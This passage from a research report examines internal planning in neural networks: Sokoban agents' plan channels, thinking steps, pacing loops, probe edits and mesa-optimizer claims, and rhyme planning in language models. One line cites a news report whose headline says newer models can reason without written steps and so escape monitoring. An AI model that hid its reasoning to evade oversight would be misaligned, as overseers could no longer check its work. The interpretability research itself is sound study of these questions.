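| CNN | Simpler feedforward network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
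| ATreeC | Network structured as a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Network structured as a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

The DRC and the two feedforward networks all beat every agent with built-in planning machinery, although the feedforward networks have neither such machinery nor a memory. The table is therefore better evidence that those planning designs suited Sokoban badly than that the DRC plans. I2A also did better in its original set-up, with a reported 90% using a model trained in advance.

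Stronger planners come closer to matching DRC agents. Bush and colleagues cite a comparison in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero, although Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agent solved 97% of its Sokoban levels with search. According to *Thinker* (2023), MCTS needs 2,000 simulations to perform well in Sokoban. A search program guided by a small DRC solved 94% of the hardest levels in 10 hours, while a nine-layer DRC without search solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

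The generalization tests are more informative about what the DRC learned. After training on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per action, did 33.5 points worse. Guez and colleagues also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance, DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%, and I2A had lost 34% in an earlier study. Memorising levels can't explain these results, but learning good general rules for pushing boxes could.

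### Six extra steps

Guez and colleagues gave the agent more time by adding up to 10 thinking steps at the start of a level, during which its actions had no effect. This raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM agent did not improve.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 2 billion steps. This nine-layer network is the one relevant to Garfinkel's argument about depth. Six thinking steps, which add 54 layers of sequential computation, raised success on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Beyond six steps, success levelled off and then fell slightly.

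That net gain of 4.7 points combines larger changes in both directions.

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.9% |
| No longer solved | 2.2% |
| Solved both times, with a higher total reward | 19.0% |
| Solved both times, with the same total reward | 50.2% |
| Solved both times, with a lower total reward | 5.3% |
| Unsolved both times | 16.5% |

The extra time let the agent solve about 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, but also made it fail about 3% of those it would have solved.

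In one level that the agent solved only with extra time, its failed attempt began with pushing a nearby box one square to the right. When it went back for another box, it could no longer get a third one to its target. With six thinking steps, it left the nearby box alone at first and solved the level. Across such levels, the agent placed its first three boxes later with extra time than in its failed attempts, as one would expect if it had stopped taking quick rewards that ruined the level.

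The choice of test levels probably makes the benefit look larger than it usually is. Guez and colleagues built the medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory erased before every action. The set therefore favours levels where it helps to carry a calculation from one step to the next. On unfiltered levels, the agent already solves 99.3% without extra time, so extra time can improve its results very little.

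### An effect that appears early and then fades

The benefit of thinking steps was already strong after 70 million steps of training, about 3.5% of the total. It grew slightly until about 200 million steps, then persisted on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The finished agent still failed almost a quarter of the medium levels without extra time, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the decline. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent learned better rules of thumb for the easier levels and learned when to take extra time for itself.

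A theoretical result makes the first half of this explanation plausible. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define thinking as an action that earns nothing and leaves the environment unchanged but leads the agent to act better afterwards. If each step of delay multiplies later rewards by a discount γ, which is less than 1, training favours a thinking step only when

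γ × (value after thinking) > value of acting now.

If γ = 0.9 and the value after thinking is 5, thinking is worthwhile when acting immediately would yield less than 4.5. An optimal policy never thinks, because it could take the better action without the delay.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent on a line of ten positions. By default it walks away from the goal, but one thinking step switches it to walking toward the goal. After one round of policy improvement, the agent thinks first and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never thinks, because the right action has become its default.

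This agent can store the best action for all ten positions, but a network with 1.29 million weights cannot do the same for every possible Sokoban level, so thinking may remain worthwhile on the hard ones. The theory also assumes that rewards are never negative, which Sokoban's step penalty violates, so it is only an analogy here, not a proof.

### Walking in circles

The DRC also sometimes delays without any intervention. It walks in a loop without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this pacing and counted 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps.

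Pacing reduced the agent's return because each move carried a 0.1-point penalty, and the agent could not stand still instead. (Guez and colleagues list a penalty of only 0.01.) A four-step loop lost 0.4 points, compared with 10 for finishing the level. Without discounting, the loop would therefore increase the expected return if it raised the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. Training also discounted later rewards by 3% per step, so delay reduced the return further.

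If the agent uses cycles to gain computing time, thinking steps should make them unnecessary. Six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the cycles in the first five moves. When the agent was about to begin a cycle, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tried replacing the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had after walking the cycle, so in those cases the cycle evidently served only to provide computing time.

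In 82% of cases, the replacement also prevented a new cycle from starting for an equally long period afterwards. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) says this confirms that the network uses cycles to form a plan. That claim is too strong, because an agent that could not decide between two routes would also walk in loops. It might set off towards one box, change course as its calculation continued, and come back. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed something like this on a level specially built with two equally good paths, where the agent took three steps to the right, returned and went left. Extra time would eliminate such loops too, even if training had never reinforced pacing as a way to gain time.

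A retraining experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still, at a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points per step, compared with 0.1 for moving. Agents stood still more often when the penalty for it was lower, but the total number of steps they spent standing still or walking in loops stayed about the same or fell slightly. This suggests that much of the looping is a learned way to wait, since an agent that loops only because it keeps changing course has no reason to stand still instead. Some loops remained, and these may have been accidental.

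Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also used a probe to read the agent's expected box pushes from its activations. They scored the probe's predictions by F1, a measure that penalises both missed pushes and false predictions and reaches 100% if there are none. On hard levels, the score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points at comparable times outside them, so the plan improved 60% faster during cycles.

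However, the comparison matched steps by when they occurred, not by how good the plan was. The plan scored 51% at the start of cycles, compared with 68% for the other steps, so it had more room to improve. In both cases, the agent closed about 2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score per step. The faster improvement during cycles is therefore not evidence that the network computes differently while pacing. The low starting score means that the agent tends to pace when its plan is still poor.

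The agent could do all this without recognising that it is pacing. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, against 13% for always answering yes. The reward could have reinforced waiting when the plan is unsettled, even if the network does not represent that it is waiting.

### From better play to planning

The DRC passes Garfinkel's time-to-think test, but the averaging Go network in the earlier table would pass it too. The meaning of the result therefore depends on what the DRC computes during the extra time.

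The benefit of extra thinking steps probably doesn't come only from giving the recurrent memory time to settle. The memory starts each level blank, and the first moves may suffer until its activations reach their normal range, but fixing this should help about equally on every level. Levels that the agent first solved with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The ordinary LSTM's memory also needs time to fill, yet it gained nothing from the extra steps. Some loops also occur later in a level, when the memory is no longer blank.

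A few levels need far more time than a general warm-up would explain. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced the network's output stage with a simpler one that could handle boards larger than 10×10, then tested the agent on levels designed by people. For most collections, two to four thinking steps helped and more did not, but the agent could solve one level only after 128 steps. It solved another with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

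Settling and planning may also be the same process. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network extends possible box routes by a few squares each time its stack runs, while stronger routes suppress weaker ones. If the network's memory settles in this way, it is settling on a plan, which would also explain why longer solutions need more time.

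A second possibility is that extra steps make the network deeper, which helps it recognise more complex patterns on the current board without considering future moves. The comparison with the feedforward ResNet gives this some support. The DRC solved 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%, but the DRC also did better on ordinary levels. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared versions of the two networks from different points in training, those that did equally well on ordinary levels did about equally well on harder ones, so recurrence does not seem to give the DRC a special advantage on the levels where planning should matter most.

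The smaller DRC(1,1) also paces and benefits from thinking steps, but the levels it solves with more time do not need longer plans than those it solves with less. An agent can evidently improve with extra time without getting better at problems that need longer plans.

If the network does plan, it probably does not search in the way a standard program does. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved the levels with A\*, a search algorithm that repeatedly expands the position with the lowest sum of

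moves made so far + estimated moves remaining.

The estimate was the sum of each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The number of positions that A\* expands with this estimate measures how much searching a level requires, and it was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the DRC needed.

This is evidence against the network examining positions one by one in an order similar to A\*'s, but much weaker evidence against search in general. A\*'s crude distance estimate can be misleading on a level that is still easy for a network with better rules of thumb. The network could also extend several routes in parallel, and the time it needs would then depend more on the length of the routes than on their number.

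The decline after too many thinking steps is also inconclusive evidence about whether the DRC searches. An exact search should not get worse on average when it examines more positions, but MuZero, which plans with a learned model, often played worse with extra simulations. The DRC also never saw a board stay completely still for many steps during training, so a long wait puts its memory in an unfamiliar situation.

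Thinking steps also closely resemble Carlsmith's repeated-input test. The agent receives the same picture several times, and what it computed from the earlier copies improves its response to the last one. The agent loses this improvement if it restarts the level with a blank memory.

Like AlphaGo's raw policy, the ResNet can't use extra time because of its design, but it still solves 97.9% of ordinary levels. Its inability to use extra time doesn't show whether it computes future pushes within a single forward pass.

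## The internal plan of the Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it computes future pushes. Bush and colleagues did this with a DRC(3,3) they had trained for 250 million steps on 8×8 boards, where it solved 97.3% of new levels. They searched the network's memory for information about later moves, tracked how that information changed as the network ran, and edited it to see whether the agent would take a different route.

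### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues began with a guess about how a network might store a plan on a grid. They gave every square two labels: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if the event doesn't happen. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, the researchers let it finish 3,000 levels and then labelled the earlier positions.

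Each layer of the network's memory holds 32 numbers per square. A linear probe with 160 weights turns these numbers into a score for each of the five labels. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the contents of the board. The table gives each probe's F1 score averaged over the five labels, so "never", the correct label for most squares, counts no more than the others.

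| What the probe reads | Player's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer activations on the square | 86% | 93% |
| Board contents of the square | 23% | 25% |
| Second-layer activations on the square and its eight neighbours | 89% | 95% |
| Board contents of the square and its eight neighbours | 46% | 52% |

A box's route depends on walls and targets all over the board. A probe that reads 32 numbers on one square can't compute that route, so the network must have computed it already. Letting the probe read the neighbouring squares too barely improves its score, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan on the square it concerns.

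The plan seems to be a set of directions tied to particular squares, which the player follows on reaching each one, rather than an ordered list of moves. Bush and colleagues trained much larger probes, which read a whole layer, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later. These did only modestly better than probes that read the raw board.

### Routes that grow and change

Bush and colleagues then drew the probe's predictions as arrows and watched them change each time the stack of layers ran. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until the two ends met.

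Some routes appeared and later disappeared. In one level, the first arrows followed the shortest route to a target, which led a box down into a corridor. A box there would have kept the player from getting behind it for the next push and cut off another box and its target. Within a few runs of the stack, the arrows switched to a longer route outside the corridor. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target and then sent one of them elsewhere.

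Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

The researchers chose these examples and designed the levels by hand, so the examples don't show how often the network revises a plan like this. A larger test used levels with a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a quick point but blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps, or nine more runs of the stack, to do as well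 when it was 14 squares long.

Twelve extra squares thus took about nine extra runs, as expected if a route grows backward from the far end by a square or so per run. But detailed information about the board also spreads through this network from square to square, so even a network using a simple rule against sealing corridors might take longer to detect a distant box. The arrows favor the first explanation. In five levels with the longest corridor, they extended backward from the far end, and the planned first push changed once they reached the entrance.

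### Making the agent take the long way round

Bush and colleagues edited these arrows to test whether the agent uses them. The probe has 32 weights for each label, and adding the weights for "left" to a square's activations makes the probe output "left" for that square.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push one box along a short or a long route. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit marked every square of the short route as "never" and put one arrow at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

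| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights often worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where the probe's weights succeeded about 20 times as often as random ones. The edit placed only one arrow on the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest.

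In another experiment, Bush and colleagues improved the agent's play on 200 levels similar to those in the corridor test, all of which it failed without thinking time. They edited only the entrance to the corridor, marking it as a square that the player would later step onto. In the second layer, this edit was often enough to make the agent push the near box out of the way and solve the level. The edit contained no information about that box, so the network must have changed its plan for the box to fit its plan for the player. This is evidence that one part of the plan constrains another, which would not happen if the agent followed a fixed set of arrows.

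The Sokoban agent therefore passes the second test, for an internal plan, much more clearly than the Leela network T82 does, because no experiment has inserted a different future move into T82.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from five thinking steps. We would expect this if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan, but most of an agent's abilities improve early in training, so many pairs of measurements would rise together anyway. Stronger evidence is that the versions that gained most were also those whose plans improved most during the thinking steps.

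### Edits on difficult levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments on the DRC(3,3) from the previous section, using standard difficult levels instead of hand-made ones. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the player's directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, excluding the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

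They also edited the activations more precisely. If h is the list of activations on a square and p is the probe's list of weights for a direction, the probe's score for that direction is p · h. The smallest edit that raises the score to at least a chosen level α is

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) × p/‖p‖²,

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For example, with h = (1, 1) and p = (3, 4), the score is 7. Raising it to 32 requires adding (3, 4), which gives h′ = (4, 5). Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

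Editing the box directions changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, while editing the player's directions did so in only 7.1%. The agent therefore seems to plan mainly the boxes' routes and work out the player's path to fit. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, leaving the directions on the other squares pointing along the old route, so a success rate of about half is quite high.

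They noticed that the agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. So they also report a best case, in which they try all three alternative directions and count a success if any works without trapping the box. The rates rise to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. However, three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, and three with a 7.1% chance each would do so 20% of the time. The best-case figures are about what repeated attempts would produce, so they don't show that the agent resisted the other edits because it foresaw a trap.

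In a simpler demonstration on a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's plan for the first four steps to send a box on a detour, and the agent followed it. When they stopped editing, the agent dropped the rest of the detour and took a shorter route, whereas an agent that only executed stored arrows would have completed the detour.

During thinking steps, the plan grew longer and predicted the agent's later moves more accurately. Some of this improvement happened within a single step, between the three runs of the stack. The plan thus improves during the same extra time that helps the agent solve more levels.

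### Boards larger than any in training

The network can play on larger boards with a simpler output stage, made of probes that read the next action. On medium levels, the network with this output stage chose the same action as the original network 77.9% of the time.

The agent solved 45% of the human-designed levels that fit on a 10×10 board, 19% of those too long in one dimension and 13% of those too long in both. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training board. On a set of simple but long zigzag mazes, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much thinking time it had.

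Memorised solutions can't explain success on boards of a new size, though general rules about nearby squares might. The sudden failure at 16×16 is easier to explain by how the network builds its routes.

### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, four of the same researchers examined the weights of this network directly. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers per square, and a channel is one of these numbers viewed as a map of the whole board. They found that many channels already work like the probe's arrows. In a "down" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the player will push a box down from there.

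The channels influence one another through kernels, 3×3 grids of weights that compute a square's new value from its own value and those of its eight neighbours. A simplified example of what the kernels do uses a 3×3 patch of a larger board, with columns a to c and rows 1 to 3 from the top. The box is on a1, the target is on c3, and walls are on b2 and c1. The only good route within the patch is down twice, then right twice.

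The network begins by marking possible moves next to important objects. Kernels that take the board as input activate "down" and "right" on the box's square, a1. They also activate "down" on c2 and "right" on b3, because a push from either square would put a box on the target.

Other kernels then extend these fragments. A push down from a1 puts the box on a2, so one kernel copies the "down" activation from a1 to a2. Another works backward, copying "right" from b3 to a3. A third kind handles turns by linking "down" on a2 to "right" on a3. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so routes tend to continue straight until something blocks them. The agent is model-free, so it was not given a world model. But because these kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, the researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model, the component of a world model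 that predicts the next state.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The "right" fragment spreads from a1 to b1 and then meets the wall on c1. The backward kernel, which normally extends a route away from the target, here carries the wall's negative value back to b1 and a1 and removes the dead end. The forward kernel also carries a negative value from c1 to c2 and removes the stray "down" fragment there.

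Finally, the directions compete. "Down" and "right" are both active on a1, and each lowers the other until only the stronger remains, so a small initial advantage is enough to settle the choice. Suppose, with invented weights, that on each run a channel's new value is 1.2 times its old value minus 0.4 times the other channel's old value. If "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, they are at 0.49 and 0.08 after three runs, and "right" is below zero after the fourth.

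| Stage | Active in the "down" channel | Active in the "right" channel |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and the target | a1, c2 | a1, b3 |
| Extend the fragments | a1, a2, c2 | a1, b1, a3, b3 |
| Remove dead ends | a1, a2 | a1 (weakened), a3, b3 |
| Choose one direction per square | a1, a2 | a3, b3 |

The real network does all of this at once and uses several channels for each direction. Some channels store moves more than about ten steps away. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later push until the player has made the earlier one, and then a short-term channel takes it over. The long-term channels are outside the competition, so the first push doesn't erase the second.

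To turn the plan into an action, further channels copy the box's route to the squares where the player has to stand. Four more channels select the next move at the player's position, and another four spread it across the board so the output stage can use it.

### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by changing them. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

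To test how the agent removes dead ends from its plan, they searched 512 levels for cases where a planned move faded just after a negative value appeared next to it. When they made that value positive, the move stopped fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. They think negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as competition between directions.

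The mechanism also explains the failure on large boards. Activation weakens as a route gets longer, and the network was trained on small boards, where activation never had to travel far. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag mazes up to 25×25 without further training, though larger multipliers sometimes made the activations chaotic. The researchers used the mechanism to predict the cause of the failure, and the success of their fix is strong evidence that they have understood this part of the network.

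Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% at best when using the probe. Editing the player's channels changed it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Probes may be less effective for editing because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

### How much of the network this explains

The researchers assigned 59 of the network's 96 channels to the plan and 16 to other functions, such as marking targets or the next action. They could not identify a function for the other 21. They then erased what groups of channels had stored from earlier runs but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels cut the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 plan channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3%.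 Most of the memory that matters for solving these levels is therefore in the channels identified as the plan.

The labels describe those channels only roughly. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 66% for box channels, 51% for player channels and 48% for channels that combine several directions. An imperfect correlation is partly expected, because a channel also holds rejected and unfinished routes, which never become moves.

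The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the researchers don't know how the agent decides when to switch. A small change elsewhere in the level, such as moving the player by one square, can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason.

The main components seem to recur across training runs. Four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights developed similar plan channels and extension kernels, and most also showed a clear competition between directions. In the original network, the competition appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of its training. This agrees with Bush and colleagues' finding that plans become readable early in training.

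### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues think the agent's method closely resembles a parallel, bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search. Their definition of search requires an agent to have several plans at once and compare their values. They saw their agent replace one plan with another, but found neither of these.

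They had looked for such values with a probe for the network's value estimate. When it read a whole layer, the probe accounted for at least 97.7% of the variation in the estimate. But they think the probe was probably just counting the squares the agent planned to cross, because every step carries a fixed penalty. When they probed individual squares, they found no sign of separate values for competing routes.

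A failed probe is weak evidence of absence, and these probes were poorly suited to finding rival plans. The direction probe picks one direction for each square, so it can't show two routes that leave the same box in different directions, whereas separate "down" and "right" channels can. In the level with two equally good routes, the path channels show both routes at once, and the network then selects one. These are two parts of the definition that were missing in 2024.

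The network may evaluate the routes' outcomes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that the activations act somewhat like values. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and both effects spread along a route. The network then selects the route with the stronger activations. In this way, it predicts at least whether a series of pushes would run into an obstacle.

But the strength of a route does not estimate the reward it would bring. Because of the step penalty, a good estimate would favour short routes, but the activations do not record length. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the researchers left three squares to build on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. Normally the network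 chooses short routes only because they take less time to build.

This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard way to solve mazes, explores in all directions at the same rate and returns the first route that reaches the goal. It also finds short routes without scoring them. Under the stricter definition, which requires selecting the plan with the highest value, the Sokoban network is a borderline case. Its routes compete on strength, which reflects whether a route works and how soon it connects, but not its value. The 2024 conclusion that the agent does not compare plans by predicted reward may therefore be correct, even though its routes compete.

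The competition is also local, between directions on one square, and no experiment has shown the network comparing complete solutions for all four boxes. Much of Sokoban's difficulty lies in the order in which the boxes move, and the mechanism explains this part of the agent's behaviour least well. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries forever to put two boxes on the same target. A program that compared complete solutions would reject that plan immediately. In Bush and colleagues' examples, however, the agent did resolve such conflicts.

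*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, citing its internal planning process and what the paper calls a learned value function. The planning process is well supported, but the case for an explicitly represented objective, which that definition also requires, is weaker. The network represents where the targets are, but its preference for putting boxes on them is built into the kernels that start routes at boxes and targets. Nobody has found a separate objective that the network uses to score its plans.

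### Other designs and another game

The DRC reuses the same three layers at every step, so it can easily extend a route a little at a time. A feedforward network has to build the whole plan in one pass. Taufeeque and colleagues probed their ResNet for future box directions and got an F1 score of 84.5%, and the probe predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. No single layer gave an F1 score above 63.9%, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The ResNet's plan, unlike the DRC's, did not improve during a level, because the network starts from scratch at every step.

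Bush and colleagues trained a different ResNet, with 24 blocks of layers, and found that the plan developed from block to block. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the player's movements until about the sixteenth, so the network may plan where the boxes should go before it plans how the player should move. In two of the four levels they show, the network had a complete solution by the tenth block. It also appeared to drop infeasible routes and to build routes from both ends, as the DRC does.

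Editing also worked on the ResNet, although Bush and colleagues had to make the edits four times as strong. Edits to the first block were very successful, even though probes read the plan more accurately in later blocks. The remaining blocks can build a plan around an early edit, while a late edit may come after the moves are already determined. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a single forward pass can produce an internal plan that guides behaviour. Nobody has yet traced the ResNet's kernels as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* did for the DRC, so the evidence that the ResNet's computation resembles search is mainly a few pictures.

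Both designs keep a grid of activations that matches the board, which suits Sokoban especially well. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. They found little with their usual probe for the player's future path, but they could predict which squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted squares tended to form connected paths that changed often. A shorter plan makes sense in a game where the ghosts keep moving, but they arrived at the 16-step target by trial and error and report no edits to the activations to test whether the agent uses this information.

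## Language models: planning inside the network and in written reasoning

The Sokoban experiments compared a network that works out its move in one forward pass with one that can keep computing over several steps. A language model can do either. In each forward pass it reads the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

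Developers first train a language model to predict text, much of it written by people. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out reasoning and an answer, and training makes the tokens that led to correct answers more probable. The trained model can answer immediately, like a raw policy, or write out its reasoning first.

### Written reasoning and tree search

Suppose a language model receives the queen position from the start of this report. If it has to answer immediately, it produces its move in only a few forward passes. If it can reason in writing first, it may propose the capture, notice Black's trapping reply, reject the capture and consider the retreat. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, which trained a language model to play chess, calls this kind of reasoning "self-guided search".

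Writing also lets the model perform many more steps in sequence. Google's Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, according to *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), so a single token gets 62 layers of sequential computation, while 500 tokens of reasoning get 31,000. Garfinkel's doubt about the depth of a forward pass doesn't apply to a system that can use thousands of passes. The model needs the written text because information only moves upward through the layers during a pass, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token.

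Written reasoning also differs from tree search in that it usually has no separate program to run the search. AlphaZero's program lists the legal moves, applies the rules, averages the values and picks the move from the visit counts. Without such a program, the policy itself has to propose moves, describe and evaluate the resulting positions, and determine when to stop. It may omit the best move or analyse a position that could not arise. Its answer may even contradict its reasoning, whereas AlphaZero's move always follows from its search.

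Language models that act as agents have a program around them, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the model's prompts, calls tools and repeatedly takes the model through reasoning, acting and observing. It could run a tree search, but in this basic loop the model still chooses which options to consider. The harness does give the model access to the real consequences of its actions. For example, if the model writes a program and the harness runs it, the model can read the actual result instead of predicting it.

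Longer reasoning often improves accuracy on maths, science and programming problems, so a model that reasons in writing can pass Garfinkel's test of choosing better with more time. It is less clear how much of the planning happens in the text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the view that the model already has a plan for its reasoning before it writes with the view that the written steps remain critical. A Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which newer models could solve much harder problems without written reasoning than older ones could. In maths, these included problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for older models.

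### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found good evidence that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan without writing out its reasoning. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

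The researchers broke the model's activations down into recognisable features, much as Lin and colleagues did with a Leela network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model shifted toward ending the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

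The researchers also inserted features for words the model had not chosen. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem's first line ended in "light", and the model rhymed it with "night". With the feature for "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the edit did more than strengthen a rhyme the model was about to use. In the example where the researchers varied the position of the edit, it worked only at the line break.

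This evidence is stronger than that for the chess network T82, where nobody has made such an edit work. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Features for two candidate words were active at once in the carrot couplet, but that doesn't show the model compared the lines those words would lead to.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two effects that a plan should have. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words before it so that the planned word fits. They looked for both in open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

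In their simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely noun is "accountant", so the model should write "an" before it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Setting features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. The planned noun therefore influenced the choice of article, which is backward planning, though only over a distance of one word.

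Results were weaker for couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and editing its rhyme features produced a chosen new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test whether the model had written the rest of the line to fit that rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model complete the line again, still steering it toward the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the line written under steering, so the rhyme features influenced the last word but did little to fit the rest of the line to it.

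Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on ordinary text prediction does little to encourage planning. During that training, the next word always comes from the existing text, even if the model predicted a different one, so the model never has to continue a sentence it has prepared badly. In reinforcement learning on its own writing, the model does have to continue from what it wrote, which may favour planning. Their experiments did not test this.

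### Rhymes in fourteen open models

Ma and Rui looked for similar planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first token of the second line. In ordinary text, probes trained to predict a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

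They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. One pair of prompts differed only in whether the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" prompt into the run on the "fright" prompt and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". They did this with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions of each. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched every layer at one position.

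| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the line break had a substantial effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect peaked at 63% in layer 33. Patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, so the model seems to move the rhyme information from the word to the line break at about that depth. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 transfer most of this information. Copying only what these heads transferred changed the rhyme 57% of the time.

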